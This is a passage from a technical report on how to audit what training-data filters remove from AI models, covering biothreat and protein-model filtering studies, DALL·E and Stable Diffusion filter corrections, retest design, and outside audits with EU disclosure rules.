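Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their answers to common health questions were often confident nonsense rather than admissions of ignorance. Asked how a cold differs from Covid, one model described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. Another attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

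A language model graded the token-filtered models' answers as less correct than the unfiltered model's, by a factor of 10 according to the paper's text and up to 20 according to a figure caption. Wrong answers about illness could hurt people, even if a developer might accept wrong answers about weapons. The auditor should record how often a model answers "I don't know" as well as how often it is right.

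O'Brien and colleagues used several versions of their filter. The strong version removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.36% in the second. In other versions, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let some through. The table shows the results. Its multiple-choice column covers only the 868 questions that were hard to guess from the options alone. Random guessing would score 25% in the first two columns of results.

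| Filter | Threat questions, multiple choice | Threat questions, fill-in | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist only, with classifier review in the second stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist with classifier review in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

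The model with the strong filter did no better than chance on the fill-in questions but still scored 10 points above chance on multiple choice. Some of that margin may come from skilful guessing, but an auditor who wants to know whether any useful knowledge remains should not rely on the fill-in result alone.

The classifier versions removed fewer documents and left almost the same gap. With review in both stages, the average of the two threat scores was 30.5%, compared with 29.9% for the strong filter. Removing much of what the blocklist caught therefore seems to have contributed little to the exclusion. The differences between the filtered models are too small to rank them, because the paper's tables give scores for the same model that differ by up to 0.7 points.

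In open-book tests, the filtered models could still use information in the prompt. A developer with this evidence can claim that the model doesn't recall certain facts, but not that it can't help someone who supplies them. The difference matters most if the model has a search tool.

### Larger models can reveal gaps that small ones miss

In both studies that trained models of several sizes, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues used three tests, and a loss appeared at different model sizes in each. The first test was predicting hidden letters. The second was predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch each other. The third was ranking mutations by their effects, and the researchers measured how well the model's ranking agreed with laboratory results on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

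The table shows the losses on viral proteins.

| Parameters | Hidden letters | Contacts between parts | Effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | Significant | No clear loss | Not significant |
| 35 million | Significant | No clear loss | Not significant |
| 150 million | Significant | 1.6 points | Not significant |
| 650 million | Significant | 1.7 points | 0.068 |
| 3 billion | Significant | 2.8 points | 0.124 |

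If the researchers had stopped at models with 150 million parameters, they would have found no significant effect on mutation prediction. A proxy that large is still one-twentieth the size of their largest model, and many auditors could not afford a proxy so close in size to the model they are auditing.

The small models had little ability that excluding viral proteins could remove. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's score for viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the score of the model trained without viral proteins rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (confidence interval 13% to 60%). The test also had only 31 sets of laboratory measurements for viral proteins, so it could have missed a modest loss at 150 million parameters.

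An auditor can draw the wrong conclusion from a proxy model that is too small to do the test task even without filtering. If the test covers the excluded subject, the developers may think their filter failed and make it broader than necessary. If it covers a neighbouring subject, they may think the filter is harmless when a larger model would have shown a loss. Checking first that the unfiltered proxy can do the task avoids both errors. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it scored at least 50% on the full threat benchmark, so that the test could detect a loss from filtering.

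Short training runs can also understate the effect of filtering. In Maiwald and colleagues' 650-million-parameter model, the viral loss from filtering kept growing at every checkpoint until training ended. They trained for 150,000 steps, while the original developers trained for 500,000, so a full-length run would probably have shown a larger effect.

Nobody knows whether the trend continues in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through the filter. An auditor of a commercial model can use these studies to decide what to test, but should not use them to predict how large the model's gap will be. Testing at a realistic scale is also expensive. The computing contract for all of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs came to $476,000, even though their models were small by commercial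 standards.

### Averages can hide where the loss falls

Maiwald and colleagues found an average loss of 0.124 in mutation prediction, but a little over half of the total loss came from retroviruses, the family of viruses that includes HIV. Retroviruses made up six of the 31 sets of measurements and had an average loss of 0.342. Without them, the overall average would have been about 0.07.

Retroviruses were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident of a loss. Another family had an average loss of 0.294, but this was based on only three sets of measurements, with a confidence interval from a loss of 0.614 to a gain of 0.025. Two other families, with 14 sets between them, each had an average loss of less than 0.02.

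Predicting hidden letters showed a similar pattern. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total loss among families with at least 20 test proteins. Most of the effect was on proteins from human viruses that were not pathogens of concern.

The researchers suggest this happened because the unfiltered models predicted retroviruses better than any other family, so filtering had more ability to remove. Filtering also tended to reduce performance more on other families that the unfiltered model predicted well. A filter's largest measured effect may therefore be on what the model would have learned best, which is not necessarily what the developers were most worried about.

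For mutation prediction, the evidence supports the conclusion that the filter reduced performance on retroviruses and had smaller or uncertain effects on the other virus families. The broader statement that "the filter reduced performance on viral proteins" is also true of these models, but a developer could easily read it as covering every virus.

Text benchmarks can have the same problem. WMDP-Bio has six groups of questions, ranging from the history of bioterrorism to specialised laboratory research. A filter could lower the overall score by removing well-known history while leaving more sensitive knowledge almost intact. If the 868 questions that are hard to guess were divided evenly, each group would have about 145. At the 20% disagreement rate used earlier, an audit could then detect only gaps of about 10 points or more within each group.

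### What else was lost

The best evidence that a deliberate exclusion can leave other knowledge intact comes from the protein models. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering changed the prediction loss on 3,000 non-viral proteins by at most 0.008, and an equivalence test ruled out an average change larger than 0.02. By comparison, removing all viral proteins and their close relatives raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161 in the 650-million-parameter model.

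The equivalence test covered only the prediction of hidden letters, and the researchers trained each model only once. The other tests were also reassuring. As model size increased, the model trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much as the unfiltered model on non-viral mutations. At the two largest sizes, it was slightly better than the unfiltered model at predicting contacts in non-viral proteins.

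The non-viral average could still hide a loss, as the viral average did. The broadest filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, and any collateral loss is most likely on proteins like these. An auditor should score the model on them separately.

The general test results in O'Brien and colleagues' study need to be interpreted with the same care. The strong filter lowered the average of the four tests by only 0.5 points, but it lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain this drop, though random variation in training might. MMLU also includes some biology, which could account for part of the drop.

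The apparent improvements also need checking. With classifier review in the second stage only, the score on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. Removing biology seems unlikely to explain such a large gain. The replacement documents may have helped, or the result may be chance. The rise also pulled up the average, which could have hidden a loss on another test.

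O'Brien and colleagues used the school and college biology sections of MMLU as their near control. Together, these sections have about 450 questions, enough to detect a gap of about 6 points at the same disagreement rate. A loss of 3 or 4 points would probably go unnoticed.

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. They also found losses that a test of factual knowledge would miss. After being trained to refuse only medical questions, the model trained on filtered documents refused general requests almost as often as medical ones. The models trained with token filtering avoided this problem, but their internal activity was less useful for telling neurology from infectious disease, so developers might find it hard to enforce a different policy for each field.

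### The cost to legitimate science

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist gives some support to the worry that filtering will hold back research. A random sample of its terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "microcephaly". A health web page explaining how an inactivated vaccine produces memory B cells would contain two listed terms, so the strong filter would remove it. The researchers allowed a term onto the list even if up to 60% of its occurrences in the labelled papers were in general biology.

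On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Precision on the web was probably much lower, because target documents are rarer there than in the test set, where they made up more than a third. The researchers also trained a model on data filtered with a more lenient classifier threshold, which removed 0.94% of the documents in the first stage of training. If that classifier was roughly right, only about one in nine documents that the strong filter removed was a target.

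O'Brien and colleagues say they chose to remove too much so as to miss as little as possible. They acknowledge that this could affect the model in ways standard benchmarks don't detect, but they regard better filter accuracy as an engineering problem that developers can solve. Their results partly support this view, since the versions with classifier review left a similar gap.

The protein study also supports the case for filtering. In a 650-million-parameter model, removing only proteins from human viruses raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102. The broadest filter removed about 42 times as many entries but raised the loss by only 0.161, so the narrow filter had nearly two-thirds of the effect. Maiwald and colleagues also found that narrow filters mostly affected the virus families they removed, so a well-chosen exclusion could preserve much of a model's knowledge of virology.

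Even a narrow filter can seriously hinder the scientists who study what it removes. The largest and clearest loss in the protein models was for retroviruses, and researchers working on HIV treatments would have good reason to want those predictions. An average over all non-viral proteins excludes this loss.

The evidence so far suggests that a careful exclusion makes a model very little worse for most users, but it does not show the same for people who work close to the excluded subject. Neither study of text filters counted ordinary virology as knowledge to keep. Rathi and Radford included it in the medicine they removed, and O'Brien and colleagues did not include it in their control. An auditor should ask vaccine researchers, hospital doctors and public health staff for tasks from their normal work, and report the model's results on these tasks separately from its general score.

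### Filtering or safeguards at the point of use

Instead of filtering a hazardous subject out of the training data, developers can let the model learn it and try to limit misuse. They can train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers on prompts and answers, and restrict who has access. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on these measures and how much on filtering.

The case for filtering is stronger when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with the weights can run the model without its external classifiers, and the developers can't recall the copies. Further training can restore excluded capabilities, but two studies, one by O'Brien and colleagues and one by Rathi and Radford, found filtering harder to undo than the safeguards they compared it with. Filtering also takes little extra computation, adding less than 1%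 to the training total in the most demanding version of O'Brien and colleagues' filter.

Filtering may help even when developers keep the weights private. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model without the relevant knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task. That would give a monitoring system more text in which to spot the problem.

The case for safeguards at the point of use is strongest for knowledge with both good and bad applications. The same fact can help a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack, and a filter can't remove it for only one of them. A developer who controls access can check who is asking and change the rules without training a new model. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, but still consider it safer while other safeguards remain easy to bypass.

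Developers can also use what the model knows. Rathi and Radford cite research in which safety classifiers worked better when they could examine a model's internal activity, not just its inputs and outputs. They describe filtering as a blunt instrument by comparison, because it removes text related to a dangerous ability, which may not be the text that teaches it.

The two sides also interpret the open-book results differently. Critics of filtering consider a model unsafe if it can use hazardous information from a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining to disrupt a model's internal processing of harmful topics, stopped models from using the supplied text. But they point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could search for it without the model, so the model may add little. This seems right for simple facts, but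 it is less convincing if the model can combine or explain material that the person would not understand alone.

A developer who hosts the model could even benefit from its ability to use supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use facts in a separate database that only trusted users can reach through the model. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to approved users. Either arrangement would reduce the harm to science, as long as approval is quick and open to researchers outside well-known institutions.

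Much of the disagreement therefore depends on who controls the model after release. If anyone can download it, safeguards that rely on the developer's supervision offer little protection, and a broader filter is easier to justify. If the developer hosts the model and can identify its users, the developer should have to show why removing the knowledge for everyone is better than restricting access to it.

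Both studies of text filters recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. An auditor then has to test each safeguard separately, because a chatbot's refusals can hide a filter's failure.

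## Correcting a gap and testing the correction

Once developers know that a filter caused a gap, they can change the filter, change how they train on the data it kept, or make up for the loss elsewhere. DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from written descriptions, is a useful example because OpenAI reported finding a gap, correcting it and retesting the model.

### The DALL·E 2 filters

In 2022, OpenAI reported that it had used classifiers to remove graphic violence and sexual content from DALL·E 2's training data, which consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all the harmful images and accepted that this would wrongly remove many others, because it reasoned that teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of the removed images did not break the company's content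 rules.

To check the filters, the company trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and violent content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it drew almost only men. The unfiltered copy had also drawn more men than women, so the filters seemed to have made an existing imbalance worse.

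The filters used only the images, but the captions made it easy to check what had been removed. OpenAI counted selected words in the captions before and after filtering, and found that "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 9%. An auditor would hardly have predicted from that figure alone that female chief executives would almost vanish from the output. The losses may have been larger in particular kinds of picture, or the model may exaggerate whatever is typical in its data.

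OpenAI suspected that its data showed women in sexualised settings more often than men, and that its classifiers might also be biased. An auditor could look at a sample of the removed images of women to tell these explanations apart. If most are harmless, the classifier needs fixing, but if most are explicit, the filter is working as intended and the developers have to rebalance the remaining data.

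### How reweighting works

OpenAI chose to rebalance the filtered data. In its example, a filter is applied to equal numbers of cat and dog photos and removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. This leaves two cats for every dog, so a model trained on the remaining photos would probably draw too many cats. The developers can correct this by doubling the training loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) on every dog photo, which has the same effect as showing the model each one twice.

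In a real dataset, nobody knows in advance which kinds of image need more weight. OpenAI therefore drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered collections and trained a classifier to guess which collection each image came from. It then gave every image in the filtered collection a weight:

**weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)**

P(unfiltered | image) is the classifier's probability that the image came from the unfiltered collection, and P(filtered | image) is one minus that. A probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. In the cat-and-dog example, dogs are half of the unfiltered photos and a third of the filtered ones, so an accurate classifier would give a dog photo a probability of 0.6 and a weight of 1.5. A cat photo would get a weight of 0.75, so each dog photo would count twice as much as each cat photo.

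The classifier has to be fairly weak, because a powerful one might learn the filter's exact rule. Every image in the filtered collection passed that rule, so the classifier would weight them all equally and correct nothing. OpenAI used a very simple classifier on top of a small version of CLIP, the image-and-caption model that Hong and colleagues audited. This classifier could pick up broad categories that the filters had thinned out without learning which individual images they would remove.

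The company then continued training the filtered GLIDE model with these weights. On the prompts where the company had noticed bias, the model's output moved much closer to that of the unfiltered model. The company also repeated the caption count, multiplying each word's count by the weight of its image. The changes for "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%, and most of the other words the company checked also moved closer to their original frequency.

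The caption count is good evidence about the data, since the classifier that set the weights had access only to images. The evidence about the model is weaker, because OpenAI published no figures for the generated pictures and tested the prompts on which it had already found the problem. It also didn't report a new test for sexual content. Reweighting could plausibly bring some back, because the highest weights go to images that resemble the removed ones. If the filters had removed many pictures of women in swimwear, for example, the remaining beach photos would get more weight.

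### The limits of reweighting

Reweighting can't help with a subject that has no examples left in the training data. Bouchard, who writes about AI research, quotes an OpenAI caption saying that the filtered model almost never drew guns for the prompt "military protest". If the filter had removed every picture of an armed soldier, giving the remaining protest pictures more weight would only make the model draw more unarmed protests.

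The surviving examples may also differ from the removed ones. Suppose a blocklist removes most pages of sexual health advice and leaves those written in euphemisms. Counting the euphemistic pages four times would restore the subject's share of the data, but the model still wouldn't learn the plain words a worried reader is likely to use.

Uneven weights also make the data behave like a smaller sample. The standard measure is

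**effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights**

If 900 items have a weight of 1 and 100 have a weight of 4, the weights add up to 1,300 and their squares to 2,500, so the effective sample size is 1,300² ÷ 2,500 = 676. An average over the weighted items is about as uncertain as an average over 676 equally weighted ones. A single extreme weight can reduce the effective size even more. With 999 items at a weight of 1 and one at 100, it is about 110. Capping the large weight at 10 would raise it to about 926, but would also weaken the correction.

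The formula comes from estimating averages, so it gives only a rough warning about training. The most likely harm from a heavy weight is memorisation, because weighting an example heavily acts much like adding copies of it. When OpenAI looked at training images that its earlier models had reproduced almost exactly, all of the images had many near-copies in the data.

Reweighting text requires a different target from reweighting images. OpenAI's filters removed about 5% of the images, so the unfiltered collection was a reasonable target. A text pipeline can remove 99% of its raw documents, most of them junk or duplicates, and weights chosen to match the raw web would favour pages that look like spam. The developers could instead train the weighting classifier to compare the filtered text with documents that reviewers judged worth keeping, sampled from both those the filters kept and those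 they removed.

### Loosening the filter

For its next image model, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says the company made its broad filters for sexual and violent images less selective and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. According to the card, this gave OpenAI more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

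An early version of DALL·E 3 could still make sexual images, and it occasionally made suggestive ones, most noticeably of women, for innocent prompts. OpenAI added a classifier to check finished images. When it detects a problem, the system generates the image again and steers away from what triggered it. On prompts chosen to provoke unintended sexual or suggestive images, the system produced them 0.7% of the time at launch. Measuring how much of the problem came from loosening the training filters would require a model trained the same way with the old filters.

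Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, loosened a filter after users complained. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the adult-content filter for version 2.0 had "dramatically cut down" the number of people in the dataset, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1, a few weeks later, the company made the filter less aggressive so that it would wrongly remove fewer images, and continued training the 2.0 model on the refiltered dataset.

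The filter estimates the probability that each image is unsafe and removes images above a threshold. Microsoft Foundry's model page, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, lists 55,000 further training steps at a threshold of 0.1, then 155,000 at 0.98. If the scores were reliable probabilities, 0.1 would imply that keeping an unsafe image was nine times as bad as removing a harmless one, and 0.98 that removing a harmless image was 49 times as bad as keeping an unsafe one. The developers' values are unlikely to have changed that much in a few weeks, so the scores were probably poor estimates of probability. If so, the developers can only choose a threshold by looking at what it removes.

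In its announcement, Stability AI showed sample pictures but no measurements, and credited the improvement to more data and training as well as the looser filter. To separate these effects, the company could have trained a second copy of the 2.0 model for the same 210,000 steps with the threshold left at 0.1.

According to Fortune (2022), Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, justified the strict original filter by telling users that the company had to prevent either pictures of children or pornographic pictures, because a model that could make both was too dangerous. A retest of version 2.1 therefore had to check whether sexual content had returned. In many countries it is illegal to test for sexual images of children by generating them, but an auditor can test separately for adult nudity and for ordinary pictures of children.

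The source data can also contain illegal content. Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a public collection of web images. LAION (2024), the organisation behind the collection, describes withdrawing it in December 2023 and then working with child-protection groups on a system to find and remove illegal content. Developers who loosen a filter should check the restored images for such content before training on them.

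If a looser filter lets some unwanted content back in, developers can try to suppress it when the model is in use. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) found that steering Stable Diffusion 1.4 away from inappropriate images during generation worked better than version 2's data filtering alone, and that using both worked best. But anyone who downloads a model can switch the steering off.

### Choosing a correction

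The best correction depends on what survived the filter and why the rest was lost.

| Correction | Works best when | How unwanted content could return |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Many varied examples survive, but their share has fallen | Through surviving items that resemble the removed ones |
| Looser threshold | Most wrongful removals have scores near the threshold | Through harmful items just past the old threshold |
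| Classifier instead of a blocklist | Harmful and harmless texts use the same words | Through documents that only the blocklist caught |
| New sources | Nobody collected the text, or almost none survives | Through the new sources |
| Later training | The model exists and retraining costs too much | Through knowledge close to a deliberate exclusion |
| Retrieval at use | The facts are rare, change often or need restricted access | Through the retrieved pages |
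| Stated limit on use | The gap is small, intended or too costly to close | Not through the statement itself |

**Replacing a blocklist.** A classifier can use context, so it may tell a clinic's leaflet from pornography when both contain the same words. Suppose a blocklist removed 30 million documents, and a new classifier would let 12 million of them back in. Reviewers read 500 of the 12 million and find that 25, or 5%, are harmful, which suggests that about 600,000 harmful documents would return. The developers must then decide whether recovering 11.4 million good documents justifies readmitting the harmful ones. The retest should also measure each group's removal rate on the same sample drawn before filtering, including documents the blocklist kept, because the classifier may remove some of them.

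**Collecting new sources.** If the missing text was never collected, the developers need new sources. They should first run a sample of the new material through the existing pipeline to check whether the filter that caused the gap would remove it too. If they buy an archive of local newspapers, the test questions should come from other newspapers in the same region. A model that does well only on questions from the purchased archive may have memorised it without getting better at local history. Where authors have asked crawlers to stay away, the developers need permission or a different source.

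**Further training on the domain.** A developer can make several of the other corrections by continuing to train an existing model, as OpenAI did to test its weights and Stability AI did to correct its threshold. This takes far less computation than starting again, but it may leave part of the gap, as fine-tuning did in Longpre and colleagues' work on data from the wrong years. The retest should cover the control domain, because a model that trains intensively on one subject can get worse at others. If the exclusion was deliberate, the retest should also cover the hazardous subject next to the restored one. For example, a developer who restores ordinary virology should repeat the biological-threat questions.

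**Retrieving facts while answering.** A system can search for information while it answers. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a mode that uses live web search when it generates pictures. Retrieval suits a model that fails questions from memory but answers them correctly when given the source text. It helps much less if the model can't follow the dialect or format of the page it finds. The auditor should test the whole system, including how it responds when a search finds nothing or returns the wrong page, and check whether it repeats excluded material from the pages it retrieves.

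Sometimes the sensible response to a gap is to tell users what the model does badly. The model card in *Update README.md*, an edit proposed by the Hugging Face user Stirling89, warns that an image model works significantly worse with prompts in other languages than with English ones. A useful warning gives the measured size of the gap and the uses it rules out. The auditor can check whether the figure still holds for the latest version and whether people who use the model through another company's app see the warning. The same edit would delete the card's advice to run the model with a safety checker, which shows how easily a warning can be lost if it exists only on a web page.

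Correcting a skewed default may not require new data. If a model seldom draws a female chief executive unprompted but draws a convincing one on request, it already has the ability. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a change to the system around the model that applies when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender. In the company's evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. DALL·E 3 used a related method, in which ChatGPT rewrote vague prompts, but early versions sometimes added people to scenes that didn't call for any. An auditor should test the model with and without such a change, because it can hide a gap that reappears when another company uses the model directly.

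### Designing the retest

A retest should compare three models: one without the filter, one with it, and the corrected one. The share of the loss that the correction recovered is

**(corrected − filtered) ÷ (unfiltered − filtered)**

In the earlier example of paired models, the filter lowered the score in the excluded domain by 14 points, from 62% to 48%. If the corrected model scores 57%, the correction recovered 9 of the 14 points, or 64%. If the correction involved extra training, the auditor should give a copy of the filtered model the same amount of ordinary training. If that copy scores 50%, the extra training accounts for 2 of the 9 points and the restored text for the other 7. The recovered share is very uncertain when the original gap was small, so the auditor should report the scores as well.

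The auditor should repeat the original test and add questions the developers haven't seen, since they may have adjusted the correction until it passed the first set. OpenAI ran similar checks after removing near-copies from its image data to prevent memorisation. It reran the 50,000 prompts that had exposed the problem, then compared each new picture with the entire training set in case the model had reproduced a different image. Neither check found any copies. OpenAI also worried that it had removed useful variety, such as the same clock showing different times, so it trained models with and without the near-copies. Human judges slightly preferred the model trained without them. This comparison tested general quality, but asking the model to draw a clock at a given time would have tested more directly whether it had lost that variety.

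The choice of prompts can reverse a result. In 2023, OpenAI reported that DALL·E 3 tended by default to draw people who looked white, female and young, a finding based on requests from early users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a later test in which 86% of the individuals DALL·E 3 drew were male. That test used prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and the early users probably asked for different things. Someone who used the first set of prompts before a correction and the second set afterwards could credit the correction with a difference that the prompts caused.

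The auditor should use the same prompts before and after the correction and report the results by type of prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial image models with 75 gender-neutral prompts about stereotypically male, stereotypically female and non-stereotypical professions. If the results were pooled, a model that draws every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman could appear balanced. The test guards against this by generating 20 images for each prompt, which shows whether a single prompt produces more than one gender. Among prompts for individuals, only 35% produced more than one gender from OpenAI's DALL·E 3, compared with 46% from its successor.

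The check for unwanted content should count what the model produces before any safeguard blocks it. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with prompts designed to break its rules, 685 of 3,112 images broke them, and the safeguards missed 27 of those. If a looser training filter doubled the 685 and the safeguards caught the same share, users would see about 54 bad images instead of 27, but the model would have made 685 more. The count before safeguards matters more for a model that anyone can download.

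OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* shows a good way to compare versions. The company ran the same prompts on the old and new models and used McNemar's test on the results. For sexual content, safeguards missed unsafe images on 2.07% of prompts with the old model, and on 0.52% and 1.04% with the two new ones. These percentages are consistent with 4, 1 and 2 images out of 193 prompts. None of the differences is significant, but with counts this small, the test could easily miss a real increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, an auditor would need about 2,300 separate prompts for each model.

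Before the retest, the developers should decide how large an increase in unwanted content they would accept. They should adopt the correction only if the confidence interval for the increase rules out anything larger. If the correction closes the gap but fails this check, they can look for a narrower filter that removes the harmful items from the restored data, then run both tests again.

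## Auditing a model whose training data is not public

Most of the checks described so far need the developers' help, because they rely on the removal log or on a second model trained without the filter. A journalist, a regulator or a company that buys access to a model usually has neither. Outsiders can still rebuild filters, test the model, compare it with other models or ask the developers for counts, but each method supports only a fairly narrow conclusion.

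### Rebuilding the filters

When developers publish a filter, anyone can run it on public web pages to see what it would remove, as Lucy and colleagues did in AboutMe. The results describe a particular model's training data only if its developers used the same version of the filter, the same threshold and similar pages.

Developers of commercial models rarely give that much detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a disclosure that EU law requires for the company's flagship model. It lists Common Crawl as a source and mentions quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering, but gives no rules, thresholds or snapshot dates.

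An outsider can run several plausible filters and report the range of removal rates. Suppose five filters remove between 25% and 60% of all pages, and between 40% and 85% of pages about local history. The second range is too wide to estimate how much local history OpenAI removed. But if each of the five filters removes local history at a higher rate than pages overall, OpenAI's filter probably does too, provided it works in a similar way. That is a big assumption, since Lucy and colleagues found that even two filters based on Wikipedia ranked topics quite differently.

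Some exclusions are easier to reconstruct. OpenAI says it designed its crawler, GPTBot, to respect robots.txt files, and that it uses a US government list of piracy markets as a signal for excluding sites. Both are public. An outsider could check the robots.txt files of 1,000 newspapers and 1,000 company blogs. If 60% of the newspapers and 5% of the blogs blocked GPTBot, this would suggest that newspapers are under-represented in what GPTBot collects, which a filter log would not show.

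A newspaper site's refusal to be crawled would not prove that its text is missing from the model. OpenAI says it collected its crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026, so the data may include pages from before the site refused. Other sites may have copied the articles, and OpenAI also gets archives through partnerships.

### Testing and comparing models

An outsider can run domain tests, with controls, on the subjects that such filters usually remove. Without paired models, though, a low score is only a reason to investigate.

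A good score can mislead too, because it shows that the model can do the task but not that the filter kept the relevant text. OpenAI says it uses specialised models to generate training data for domains, languages and formats where data is scarce. If a filter had removed most writing in a dialect, generated examples might still be enough for the model to pass a multiple-choice test.

Many companies don't show outsiders the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, so testers can't measure its prediction loss. Companies can also change the system behind a product without notice. Testers should use a fixed version of the model, turn off web search and record the date.

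Comparing models whose developers describe different filters can add some evidence about causes. Suppose three out of seven models were trained with a strict blocklist of sexual words, and those three had the lowest scores on sexual health. If the blocklist made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 35. But developers who use strict blocklists may also train their models to refuse more often, which could produce the same pattern. Successive versions from one developer make a better comparison, as long as the developer changed little else. Stable Diffusion 2.1 used a looser filter than 2.0, but it also had extra training, which made the filter's effect hard to isolate.

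Open models are also useful for checking the test. If a test can't detect the gap in an open model with a known exclusion, a negative result on a closed model is little evidence that the closed model has no gap.

### Asking the developers for counts

An outside auditor can learn much more if the developers agree to answer questions from their log. The auditor sends a list of web addresses, and the developers report how many of those pages they never collected, how many each filter removed and how many they kept. They don't have to reveal the pages' text or the filters' thresholds.

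Suppose the list has 1,000 pages from local newspapers and 1,000 from national ones, all of which the developers collected. If the pipeline removed 62% of the local pages and 41% of the national ones, the difference is 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 25. This is direct evidence about the pipeline, but the interval is too narrow if many pages come from the same few sites.

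The auditor has to trust the developers' answers, but can make false ones harder to give. The list can include addresses that never existed and pages published after the crawl ended, which should come back as "never collected". The auditor can also resubmit some pages in a later batch to check that the counts agree. If the developers publish a hash of the log before they see the list, they can't alter the log afterwards without changing the hash. These checks would not reveal a log that was wrong from the start.

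Counts can't show whether the removals were justified. To judge that, the auditor needs supervised access, which means working with the log and a sample of the removed text on the developers' systems. The developers may reasonably check what the auditor copies from those systems, but they shouldn't choose the sample.

### Why membership tests are weak evidence of exclusion

A membership-inference test is meant to detect whether a particular document was in the training data, often by checking whether the model predicts the document's exact wording unusually well. A negative result for a set of parish minutes does not show that a filter removed them, because a large model may be trained on a document only once among trillions of tokens, and that can leave no detectable trace.

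Suppose a test flags 10% of the documents that were in the training data and 1% of those that were not. If an auditor initially thinks a document has a 50% chance of having been in the training data, a positive result should raise that to 91%, while a negative result should lower it only to 48%.

An auditor can estimate how much of a collection was in the training data by testing many documents from it. Suppose a test flags 10% of documents that were in the training data and 1% of those that were not. If it flags 15 out of 1,000 parish minutes, the estimated share in the training data is (1.5% − 1%) ÷ (10% − 1%), or about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 14%. This would be good evidence that most of the minutes were absent, if the 10% and 1% rates were right for parish minutes. To measure those rates, the auditor needs similar documents that are known to have been in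 or out of the training data, and outsiders rarely have them. Documents written after training ended were certainly out, but they mention newer people and events, so the test may be detecting their age.

Even proof that a document is absent from the training data would not show that a filter removed it. The developers may never have collected it, may have kept another copy of the same text instead, or may have left it out when they chose the final mixture.

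### What the law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, so most of it covers what the developers used. The table shows which parts of the form mention removal.

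| Part of the form | What developers must describe | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Their general approach to selection, if they used only part of a large dataset | The rules, the thresholds and how much they rejected |
| Crawled data | How the crawler treats robots.txt and paywalls, and which sites supplied the most text | Sites that refused the crawler or lost all their text to filters |
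| Copyright | How they respect opt-outs | Which sites opted out |
| Illegal content | Their removal measures, in general terms | Business practices and trade secrets |
| Other processing | Nothing, as this part is optional | Everything |

The part on illegal content expressly leaves out "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", and quality classifiers are a clear example. Developers also report the size of their data only after processing, and only in three broad ranges. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. A reader therefore can't calculate how much the filters removed.

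An auditor could check the list of sites for large ones that are missing. Developers have to name the top 10% of the sites they scraped, ranked by amount of content, while small companies can name the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is lower. But the ranking depends on how much developers scraped from each site, so a site that lost 90% of its pages to a filter could still appear near the top.

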